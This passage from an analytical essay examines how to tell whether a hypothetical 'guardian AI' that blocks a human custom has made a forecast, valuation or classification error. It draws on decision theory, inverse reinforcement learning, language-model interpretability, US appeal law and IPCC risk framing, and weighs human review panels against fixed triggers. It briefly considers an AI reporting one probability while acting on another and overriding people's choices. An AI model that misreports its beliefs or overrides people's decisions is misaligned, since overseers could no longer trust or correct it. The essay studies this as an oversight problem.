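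Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane illustrated the problem in 1990 with two currencies, and Baccelli's *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (2019) gives a version with numbers. Suppose a bettor would as soon win a prize in francs if it rains as win the same prize if it stays dry. The bettor seems to give rain a probability of 1/2. Suppose also that a franc is worth one crown if it rains but only half a crown if it stays dry. A prize of one crown is then worth one franc in the rain and two francs in dry weather, so the bettor would rather win crowns when it is dry. An observer who assumes that a crown is equally valuable in any weather will conclude that the bettor gives rain a probability of 1/3.

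Catastrophes are especially likely to cause this problem. Baccelli imagines a political expert who is sure that a candidate will win an election. She thinks his victory would be an irreversible disaster, after which she would not care about her winnings. She therefore has no reason to bet on him, and an observer who sees only her bets will infer that she expects him to lose. Similarly, an AI that thought nothing else mattered after a catastrophe would bet as though it thought the catastrophe impossible.

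### Assumptions that make beliefs identifiable

The simplest remedy is Savage's own assumption that utility doesn't depend on the state. For people this is often only a convention, but engineers may have good grounds for assuming it of an AI if they set its losses themselves. If they know that the AI assigns a power cut a loss of 10 in every state, they can infer its forecast from the difference between 9 and 3.

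When the mathematician Robert Aumann raised the problem of state-dependent utility, Savage replied that outcomes should include the state. On this view, "$50 after a successful operation" and "$50 after a failed one" are different outcomes, so each has a fixed utility. Baccelli objects that the theory then requires people to rank impossible options, such as one that delivers "$50 after a successful operation" even if the operation fails. Savage's reply also rules out state-dependent utility by definition, although insurance economists have good reasons to study it.

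Another solution is to ask about imaginary situations. Karni, Schmeidler and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, required a person's actual preferences to be consistent with those they would have if the states had certain hypothetical probabilities. But Karni and Mongin (2000), in *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices*, pointed out that the result depends on which hypothetical probabilities the theorist picks, whereas an earlier system by Karni and Schmeidler gives a unique answer. Karni and Schmeidler (2016), in *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences*, generalised that system, in which people rank lotteries over combinations of a state and a prize.

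For example, observers could tell each AI to suppose that the custom has an even chance of lasting, and ask whether it would rather have the power cut if the custom lasts or if it fades. The pessimistic AI would be indifferent, while the severe AI would much prefer the power cut to come if the custom fades. Because the question fixes the probabilities, the answers depend only on utilities. Once observers know the utilities, they can work out the AI's real probabilities from its decisions. However, the answers describe what an AI would choose if it held a belief it does not hold, so no actual choice can confirm them.

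Sometimes an agent's decisions alone are enough to identify its beliefs. They reveal more when the agent can influence events, and Baccelli proves that under certain assumptions they can reveal its beliefs fully. The guardian AI does influence events, but it doesn't meet the assumption that the penalty for using influence is the same however the agent uses it. The penalty is 20 for blocking the custom and zero for leaving people alone.

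Agents that do not maximise expected utility can also reveal more about their values. In *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, Mononen considers a person who buys health insurance. The person may think injury is likely, or may think it is unlikely but would be very bad, and the purchase fits both explanations equally well. But a buyer who has no definite probability in mind and judges each contract by its worst case will insure until injury and health are equally good, so the purchase reveals how the two compare. An AI that used a range of probabilities might reveal its values in a similar way, but the guardian's rule uses a single probability.

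The distinction matters because the two mistakes have different remedies. Mononen gives the example of a government that wants more drivers to wear seat belts. If drivers find the belts uncomfortable, the government should have the belts redesigned, but if they think only reckless drivers crash, it should run an information campaign.

### When the agent may be irrational

So far we have assumed that both AIs reliably do what their probabilities and utilities recommend. If they might not, their decisions reveal even less. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) imagine an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation and wants to infer the person's goals. In their model, a reward function *R* scores each action in each situation, and a planner *p* turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner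 contains all of the person's skills, biases and false beliefs, so forecast errors belong to the planner and valuation errors to the reward function. The pair fits the person's behaviour π if *p*(*R*) = π.

Any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner, because the planner could ignore the reward function and always produce that behaviour. An AI that blocks every decline in population might dislike declines and plan well. It might want nothing and block them out of something like habit. Or it might love declines but plan so badly that it always prevents them.

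This problem is worse than the ones researchers already knew about. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies agents that always choose optimally. An observer who watches such an agent in well-chosen environments can learn everything about its reward function except little more than the choice of units. If the agent may be irrational, watching it in more environments may not help.

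Scientists usually prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Any planner and reward function that fit the AI's behaviour, π, also generate it, so the pair cannot be much simpler than π itself. "Wants nothing and always does π" and "wants only to do π" are useless explanations, but they are barely more complex than π, which makes them among the simplest possible. Reversing every reward, and having the planner reverse them back, also adds very little complexity. Simplicity therefore cannot distinguish an AI that hates catastrophes from one that loves them but plans to get the opposite of what it wants.

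A realistic account of a person is probably longer because it has to specify each bias in detail, including why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this step without proving it. The other steps assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could invent a language in which the realistic account was the shortest.

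They describe their result as an instance of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", where behaviour is the "is" and the reward function is the "ought". The comparison is somewhat misleading, because what an agent wants is also a fact, even if its behaviour does not reveal it.

People often agree when they interpret one another's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these assumptions normative and hold that nobody could learn them from observation alone.

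Nobody has overturned the impossibility result, but later researchers have asked how much observers can learn if they make assumptions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which reward functions remain possible under the most common models of behaviour, and how far real behaviour can depart from each model before the inference fails. They also summarise two earlier experiments. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the model of behaviour from data in a separate step and ran into serious practical difficulties. Chan and colleagues (2021) reported that a wrong model can cause large errors about rewards, but that these shrink as the model becomes more accurate.

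In familiar settings, reasonable assumptions are often enough to tell a mistaken forecast from a mistaken valuation. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reports that researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers weigh time, distance, safety and scenery, and that the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Chess is easier still because everyone knows the reward, so a player who walks into checkmate while trying to win has misjudged the position. An AI's override that prevents an unprecedented decline is much harder to interpret, because observers have neither a long record of similar decisions nor an agreed account of what the AI's goals should have been.

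### What reports add

The easiest way to tell the pessimistic AI from the severe one is to ask them. The pessimistic AI would report a probability of 0.9 and a loss of 30, and the severe one a probability of 0.3 and a loss of 90. But a system could report one probability and act on another, even if nobody designed it to mislead. Economists have traditionally preferred bets to reports partly because a bet shows which beliefs someone is prepared to act on.

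Decisions can expose some false reports. An AI that reported a probability of 0.9 and a loss of 10 would have had no reason to accept an override cost of 20. But the decision to block the custom fits "0.9 and 30" and "0.3 and 90" equally well. Observers can use it to check the product of probability and loss, but not how the AI divided that product between forecast and valuation.

Honest reports can also mislead if they name outcomes with thick words. Suppose two AIs both assign a probability of 0.2 to the population falling to 80 million because governments eventually force people to keep the custom, 0.6 to the same fall with everyone free to have more children, and 0.2 to no fall. Both assign a loss of 100 to the forced decline, 10 to the free one and 0 to no decline, so both calculate an expected loss of 20 + 6 = 26 and block the custom.

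If one AI uses "collapse" for any steep fall in population, it will report a 0.8 probability of collapse, with an average loss of 26 / 0.8 = 32.5. If the other uses "collapse" only for a forced decline, it will report a 0.2 probability of collapse, with a loss of 100, and list the free decline separately. The AIs disagree only about whether to call a free decline a collapse, but anyone who compared the two reports would think they disagreed about both the future and how bad it would be.

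Engineers could avoid this by requiring the AI to describe outcomes in plain terms, such as "80 million people in 200 years, no early deaths, 57 per cent of people over 60". But which facts to include depends on what matters, as Broome's rule for distinguishing outcomes showed. A plain report on the burning of a people's ancient literature might give the area of the building, the cost of the damage and the number of injuries, but omit that the books were the last copies.

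A plain report would also hide classification errors, because it would leave out the classification. If the AI blocked the free decline because it mistook the decline for a "collapse", its plain description and its valuation of a free decline could both be correct, and neither would explain the override.

It would be more useful to ask for four things: a plain description of the outcome, the category the AI puts it in, the loss it assigns to that category, and the loss it assigns to this outcome as described. If the AI answers "80 million people, all free to have more children", "collapse", "100" and "10", the gap between the last two numbers points to the classification. Engineers might still argue about whether the mistake was factual or evaluative, but they would at least know where to look. (If the losses are meant to reflect somebody's preferences, the report should also say whose.)

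### Concepts as a further unknown

An observer who considers only an agent's probabilities and values can misjudge the agent by overlooking how it represents its situation. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) give the example of someone who stands in a bike lane without knowing what a bike lane is. An observer who assumes that the person does know might conclude that they want to be hit by a bicycle.

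To test the idea, the researchers simulated people walking through simple mazes. In a matching story, Alice prefers the coffee at a bakery to the coffee at a fast food restaurant, but she can reach the bakery only by cutting through a building. She doesn't realise the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. A standard program that inferred only her preferences would wrongly infer, with high confidence, that she preferred the restaurant. A program that also accounted for what she knew about the buildings got her preference right. The researchers then showed the same kinds of routes to 100 people, whose judgments were closer to the second program's.

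The researchers also give a formula for how large the resulting errors can be. If a reward counts for 10 per cent less with each step into the future and no reward exceeds 1, a mismatch of 0.1 between the real and imagined effects of actions could change the total value by up to 9. The highest possible total is 10, which would take a reward of 1 at every step forever.

This early, small-scale result supports asking about classification as well as forecasts and values. But the "concepts" in the simulation are beliefs about what will happen if someone walks in a certain direction, so Alice's mistake resembles a forecast error, which she would correct as soon as someone opened the door. People can agree about what will happen and still disagree about whether a free decline is a catastrophe, and the simulation doesn't cover disagreements of that kind.

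### Looking inside a language model

If an AI stored its forecasts and valuations separately, engineers could examine each. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, looked for a similar separation between moral, grammatical and economic value in language models. These kinds of value are distinct, since a sentence about a terrible act can be grammatical and a watch costs the same whatever its owner does.

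Researchers wrote sentences about 17 actions, from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer medicine. One set of 68 sentences had four versions for each action, with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. A second set mentioned an irrelevant object in the background, such as a $25 watch or a $7,500 one. The models rated the sentences for morality and for either grammar or economic value. People also rated the first set, and their moral and grammatical ratings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05.

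Many models separated moral value from other kinds of value less well. Qwen2.5 7B, a small model from Alibaba, rated sentences for grammar on a scale from −10 to 10. It gave −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children and 9.29 to a sentence about paying for clean water.

| Model | Grammar ratings and human moral ratings | Economic ratings and human moral ratings | Economic ratings and actual prices |
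|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.54 |

The influence ran in only one direction, since the models' moral ratings closely matched human ones and hardly responded to grammar or price. The large closed models did not show the confusion in their ratings, so a guardian AI built on a leading model might not have this fault. But Cho and colleagues found signs of it in the GPT and Gemini families' embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers.

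They then examined activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They found a direction that represents moral value by subtracting the average activations for 48 bad deeds from those for 48 good ones, and they found directions for grammar and price in a similar way. These directions overlapped in most of the models they examined. When they reversed the moral direction inside Qwen2.5 7B while it was rating economic value, the correlation between its ratings and actual prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Its grammar ratings also improved. This suggests that moral information had been interfering. The evidence would be clearer if removing the direction had worked, but that gave unreliable results, so they reversed it instead.

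The price ratings are the most relevant to the guardian AI, because a watch's price is a matter of fact, yet the moral content of a sentence distorted the models' estimates of it. If the badness of an outcome similarly distorted an AI's estimate of its probability, the AI could sincerely report a forecast that was partly a valuation. But Cho and colleagues did not ask the models for forecasts, and none of their three kinds of value corresponds to "catastrophe". Overlapping directions also would not show that description and evaluation are inseparable in a concept. People easily tell good grammar from good deeds, so the overlap looks like a defect in some models rather than a feature of the concepts.

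Engineers could probably adapt the method by writing pairs of descriptions that differ only in whether people chose a decline, finding the direction that represents that difference, and reversing it while the AI considers the custom. If the AI stopped calling the decline a catastrophe but still assigned the same probability to a population of 80 million and the same loss to each fully described outcome, the mistake would be in its classification. If the probability also changed, the engineers would need to find out whether the AI had a good reason for the change, since people may be more likely to keep a custom they chose.

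## How do courts and climate scientists divide such judgments?

When a guardian AI foresees an outcome correctly but wrongly calls it a catastrophe, somebody must have the authority to correct it. Courts have long faced a similar problem, because once a judge has established what happened to someone, the judge must still decide whether it amounts to "persecution" or "hardship". Climate scientists face it too, because governments have agreed to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate and want to know how much warming counts as dangerous.

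### Mixed questions

In the United States, appeal courts decide questions of law, such as what a statute means, afresh (*de novo*). On questions of fact, such as who did what and when, they defer to the judge who heard the witnesses, and usually step in only if that judge made a clear error. Judges also have to decide whether the established facts meet a legal standard, which lawyers call a mixed question of law and fact.

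The U.S. Supreme Court's *U. S. Bank N. A. v. Village at Lakeridge, LLC* (2018) concerned a bankrupt company, Lakeridge, that owed more than $10 million to a bank and $2.76 million to its parent company. The bank rejected Lakeridge's plan for dealing with its debts, so the plan needed the consent of another creditor who was not an "insider". The parent company was an insider. One of its board members, Kathleen Bartlett, offered the parent's claim to a retired surgeon, Robert Rabkin, who bought it for $5,000 and approved the plan. The bank argued that Rabkin should also count as an insider because he was romantically involved with Bartlett.

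The bankruptcy judge had to choose a legal test for insiders, establish the facts about the relationship and the sale, and decide whether those facts met the test. Under the test the lower courts used, Rabkin was not an insider if the sale was at arm's length, meaning the two sides dealt with each other as strangers would. Everyone agreed that appeal judges should review the choice of test afresh and defer on the facts, but they disagreed about how to review the decision on whether the facts met the test.

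The justices held unanimously that an appeal court should normally decide a mixed question afresh if answering it mainly requires developing principles to guide later cases, and defer to the lower court if it mainly requires weighing the details of a single case. Whether Rabkin and the seller had acted like strangers was "about as factual sounding as any mixed question gets", so the bankruptcy judge's answer stood. Many constitutional questions, such as whether a confession was voluntary, are an exception, and appeal courts often decide them afresh even when most of the work is factual.

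Writing for four of the justices, Sonia Sotomayor doubted that the arm's-length test, which the U.S. Supreme Court had taken as given, was the right one. It would allow an insider's romantic partner, even one who behaved like a spouse in almost every respect, to avoid being labelled an insider by buying at arm's length. A better test might involve more legal work and therefore call for stricter review. The choice of definition matters in the same way for "collapse". Applying the term is mostly factual if designers define it as a fall in population of more than 90 per cent, but not if they define it as the loss of what makes a society worth preserving.

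### Hardship and persecution

"Insider" is not a very evaluative word. Immigration law uses some evaluative words that are much closer to "catastrophe", and they have led to disputes about whether courts may review a classification at all.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Guerrero-Lasprilla v. Barr* (2020), two men deported after drug crimes asked to reopen their cases years after the 90-day deadline. The Board of Immigration Appeals, which reviews immigration judges' decisions, refused because it found that the men had not been diligent enough. By statute, courts could consider only constitutional claims and "questions of law" in such cases. Seven of the nine justices held that this phrase covers the application of a legal standard to settled facts. Stephen Breyer wrote for the majority that otherwise the board could recite the correct standard and then apply it in a way that contradicted established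 law.

In dissent, Clarence Thomas pointed out that the Court had recognised questions of law, questions of fact and mixed questions as separate categories for more than a century. He argued that a statute that mentions only "questions of law" therefore leaves out mixed questions. The majority did not deny that mixed questions exist, but held that Congress's phrase was broad enough to include them.

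The U.S. Supreme Court's *Wilkinson v. Garland* (2024) extended this rule to an openly evaluative standard. An immigration judge may let someone stay in the country if, among other conditions, deportation would cause "exceptional and extremely unusual hardship" to a close relative who is a citizen or permanent resident. Situ Wilkinson's seven-year-old son had severe asthma and relied on him for money and emotional support. The immigration judge believed every witness but concluded that the boy's hardship would be no greater than children normally suffer when a parent is deported. The justices held that whether the hardship met the standard was "inescapably" a mixed question of law and fact, so Wilkinson could appeal. But they added that the appeal court should review the decision deferentially, because the question was mostly factual.

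They also listed findings that courts still could not review, including how seriously ill a relative is. "Serious" looks evaluative, so the Court seems to have treated an evaluation within the findings as factual and only the overall verdict as mixed. This may be sensible, since a doctor can usually establish that asthma is severe, much as Foot thought a doctor could establish an injury. But it suggests that a "fact" in this area of law is any finding on which the first judge's decision is final, whether or not it involves values.

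Even if an immigration judge finds the hardship great enough, the judge may refuse to let the person stay, and courts cannot review that choice as a question of law. The difference between these two decisions is similar to the difference between deciding that an outcome is a catastrophe and deciding to block it.

"Persecution" has been harder to classify. *The Toll Paid When Adjudicators Err* (2024), a law journal article, sorts the five core elements of the legal definition of a refugee, including persecution, into factual, legal and mixed. Five appeal courts deferred to immigration officials on both what had happened and whether it was persecution. Six others said they deferred only on what had happened and decided for themselves whether it was persecution, though they did not always follow this rule.

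On 4 March 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi* that even when nobody disputes the facts, a court must accept immigration officials' conclusion about persecution unless any reasonable judge would have to reach the opposite one. Douglas Urias-Orellana had fled El Salvador with his family after a hitman shot two of his half-brothers and vowed to kill the rest of the family. The immigration judge believed him but held that the threats did not amount to persecution because they had not been menacing enough to cause "significant actual suffering or harm". The justices unanimously ruled against the family.

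The Department of Justice had argued that deciding whether past events were bad enough to be persecution mainly involves weighing evidence and drawing factual inferences. Ketanji Brown Jackson's opinion for the Court gave this view some support but relied mostly on a 1992 precedent and on changes Congress made to the statute in 1996. The ruling is therefore weak evidence that "persecution" is a largely factual term. It also left open how to define persecution, a question that even the government agreed courts should decide afresh.

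The immigration cases treat the same kind of judgment in two ways. Courts count applying a standard to agreed facts as a "question of law" when deciding whether they may hear an appeal. In persecution cases, they give it the same deference as a "finding of fact" when deciding how closely to review it. Jackson saw no conflict, because the two provisions serve different purposes. The courts have kept their third category, and they decide who makes the final decision on it by looking at statutes, precedents and which judge is better placed to answer.

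The designers of a guardian AI could likewise decide who classifies outcomes without first settling whether thick concepts have separable parts. The analogy is imperfect because law is not value. Whether a deadline is 90 days is a legal question that involves no evaluation, and a court can end a legal dispute by ruling on it. A ruling that the shrinking population is a catastrophe would settle what the AI may do, but people could still reasonably think the ruling was wrong.

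### "Dangerous" climate change

In the 1992 United Nations climate convention, governments agreed to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate. The convention does not specify that level, but it says governments should reach it soon enough that ecosystems can adapt naturally, food production is not threatened, and economic development can continue sustainably. These conditions narrow the meaning of "dangerous", but people can still disagree about how large a risk to harvests counts as a threat.

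The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses research for governments, said in its 2001 synthesis report that the natural, technical and social sciences can supply essential evidence about what is dangerous. It added that deciding what counts as dangerous is a value judgment, which societies make through political processes.

The 2001 assessment therefore organised the evidence under five "reasons for concern":

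- harm to unique and threatened systems, such as coral reefs
- extreme weather
- the uneven distribution of harm between regions and groups
- total damage worldwide
- large, abrupt changes, such as the collapse of an ice sheet

A diagram nicknamed "burning embers" gives each reason for concern a bar that changes colour from white through yellow to red as the temperature rises. Readers can look at the bar that covers what they care about most, such as coral reefs or poor farmers. Governments later chose their own limits in the 2015 Paris Agreement, in which they undertook to hold warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C.

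Scientists make value judgments well before governments choose a limit, though. In the IPCC's 2014 report, a "moderate" risk is one where scientists can already detect effects and attribute them to climate change with at least medium confidence. This definition is mostly descriptive, although, as Douglas would point out, somebody has to decide how much confidence is enough. A "high" risk involves "severe and widespread" effects, and "severe" is an evaluation. Adding up total damage is also partly evaluative, since it requires a common unit for lost crops, lost homes and lost species.

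The geographer Martin Mahony has traced a long argument among scientists and officials over whether the diagram is objective enough, because experts use judgment to decide where each colour begins. The IPCC left an updated version out of its 2007 report, and Joel Smith and colleagues published it in a journal two years later. In 2022 the IPCC concluded that all five risks become high or very high at lower temperatures than it had estimated in 2014, and attributed the change to new evidence and better understanding. But readers who saw only the colours could not tell whether the experts had changed their forecasts or their idea of what is severe.

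These criticisms would be decisive if the IPCC had to keep all evaluation out of its reports. They matter less if it aims only to leave the final verdict to governments and make the experts' own judgments easy to find. A government that disagrees about what is "severe" can read the criteria and the underlying studies and set a different threshold.

### Three arrangements for a guardian AI

A guardian AI could follow fixed numerical triggers, give people a descriptive forecast and let them classify it, or reach a full verdict that people can appeal. Nobody has tried any of these with such a system, so any comparison relies on analogy with the courts and the IPCC.

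Suppose a fixed trigger requires the AI to block any custom that is more than 50 per cent likely to reduce the population below 1 billion within 200 years. The AI estimates a 90 per cent chance that having smaller generations will reduce the population to 80 million, so it blocks the custom. Fixed triggers help expose forecast errors, because demographers can check the AI's estimate against the evidence. The AI is also unlikely to make a classification error, since it only has to compare numbers.

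But if a decline that people have chosen is not a catastrophe, the override is wrong even though the AI followed its instructions. The mistake is in the trigger, so engineers would not find it by examining the AI. A trigger that counted deaths, as California's SB 53 does in part, could fail in the opposite way. The custom would not set it off, but neither would a government that forced everyone to have fewer children, as long as nobody died early.

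The designers could add "unless people chose it", but then someone would have to judge whether couples under heavy social pressure had really chosen. The bankruptcy statute in the Lakeridge case suggests a compromise. It lists some insiders, such as directors and officers, and courts have read the word "includes" as letting them add similar people. Triggers could cover the clearest catastrophes in the same way and leave the rest to human judgment.

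When people classify the forecast, the AI only describes the decline in plain terms and reports its probability, and people decide whether the decline is a catastrophe. They may decide badly, but they have to argue openly about how to classify the decline and how bad it would be, so others can challenge them.

People are less likely to notice deliberate caution in the probability, or omissions from the description, such as the death of hundreds of small languages. The reasons for concern suggest a partial remedy for omissions. People with different values could agree in advance on headings that every report must cover, such as the care of the old, the survival of languages and the chance of recovery, so that readers could at least notice an empty one.

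It also matters who does the classifying. If the people who adopted the custom do it, they will probably repeat the answer they have already given. That is no problem if the AI's job is to make sure people know what they are choosing, but it gives very little protection if the job is to guard humanity against its own considered mistakes.

The AI could instead forecast the decline, classify it as a catastrophe and block the custom, and anyone could then appeal to a panel of people. The panel could find a mistake much more easily if the AI had to give separate findings on the forecast, the classification and the valuation, as judges do on law and fact.

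The panel would also need to know how far to defer to the AI. By the reasoning in Lakeridge, it should usually defer on the forecast, because the AI knows the data better, but decide for itself what "catastrophe" means. Whether a freely chosen decline can be a catastrophe is a mixed question, but answering it would set a principle for later cases, so the panel should probably decide that for itself too. The exception for constitutional questions also supports deciding afresh, since an override takes an important decision out of people's hands.

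If the panel instead followed the rule for persecution, it would uphold any classification that a reasonable judge could accept. Reasonable people disagree about the shrinking population, so the panel would uphold the override, but it would also have upheld a decision to leave the custom alone. The AI's first classification would therefore settle the matter, and the panel would not correct a classification error if it was a reasonable one.

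Appeals also tend to miss cases where the AI wrongly fails to act. If it mistook a forced decline for a free one, there would be no override to appeal, so the panel would need the power to hear complaints about inaction.

Leaving the classification to people seems the best of the three options for the shrinking population, because the decline takes 200 years and a few years of argument would do little harm. It would work poorly for an engineered virus that somebody could release within the hour. Almost everyone agrees that such a release would be a catastrophe, so a fixed trigger would do less harm there, and a panel could review the override afterwards.
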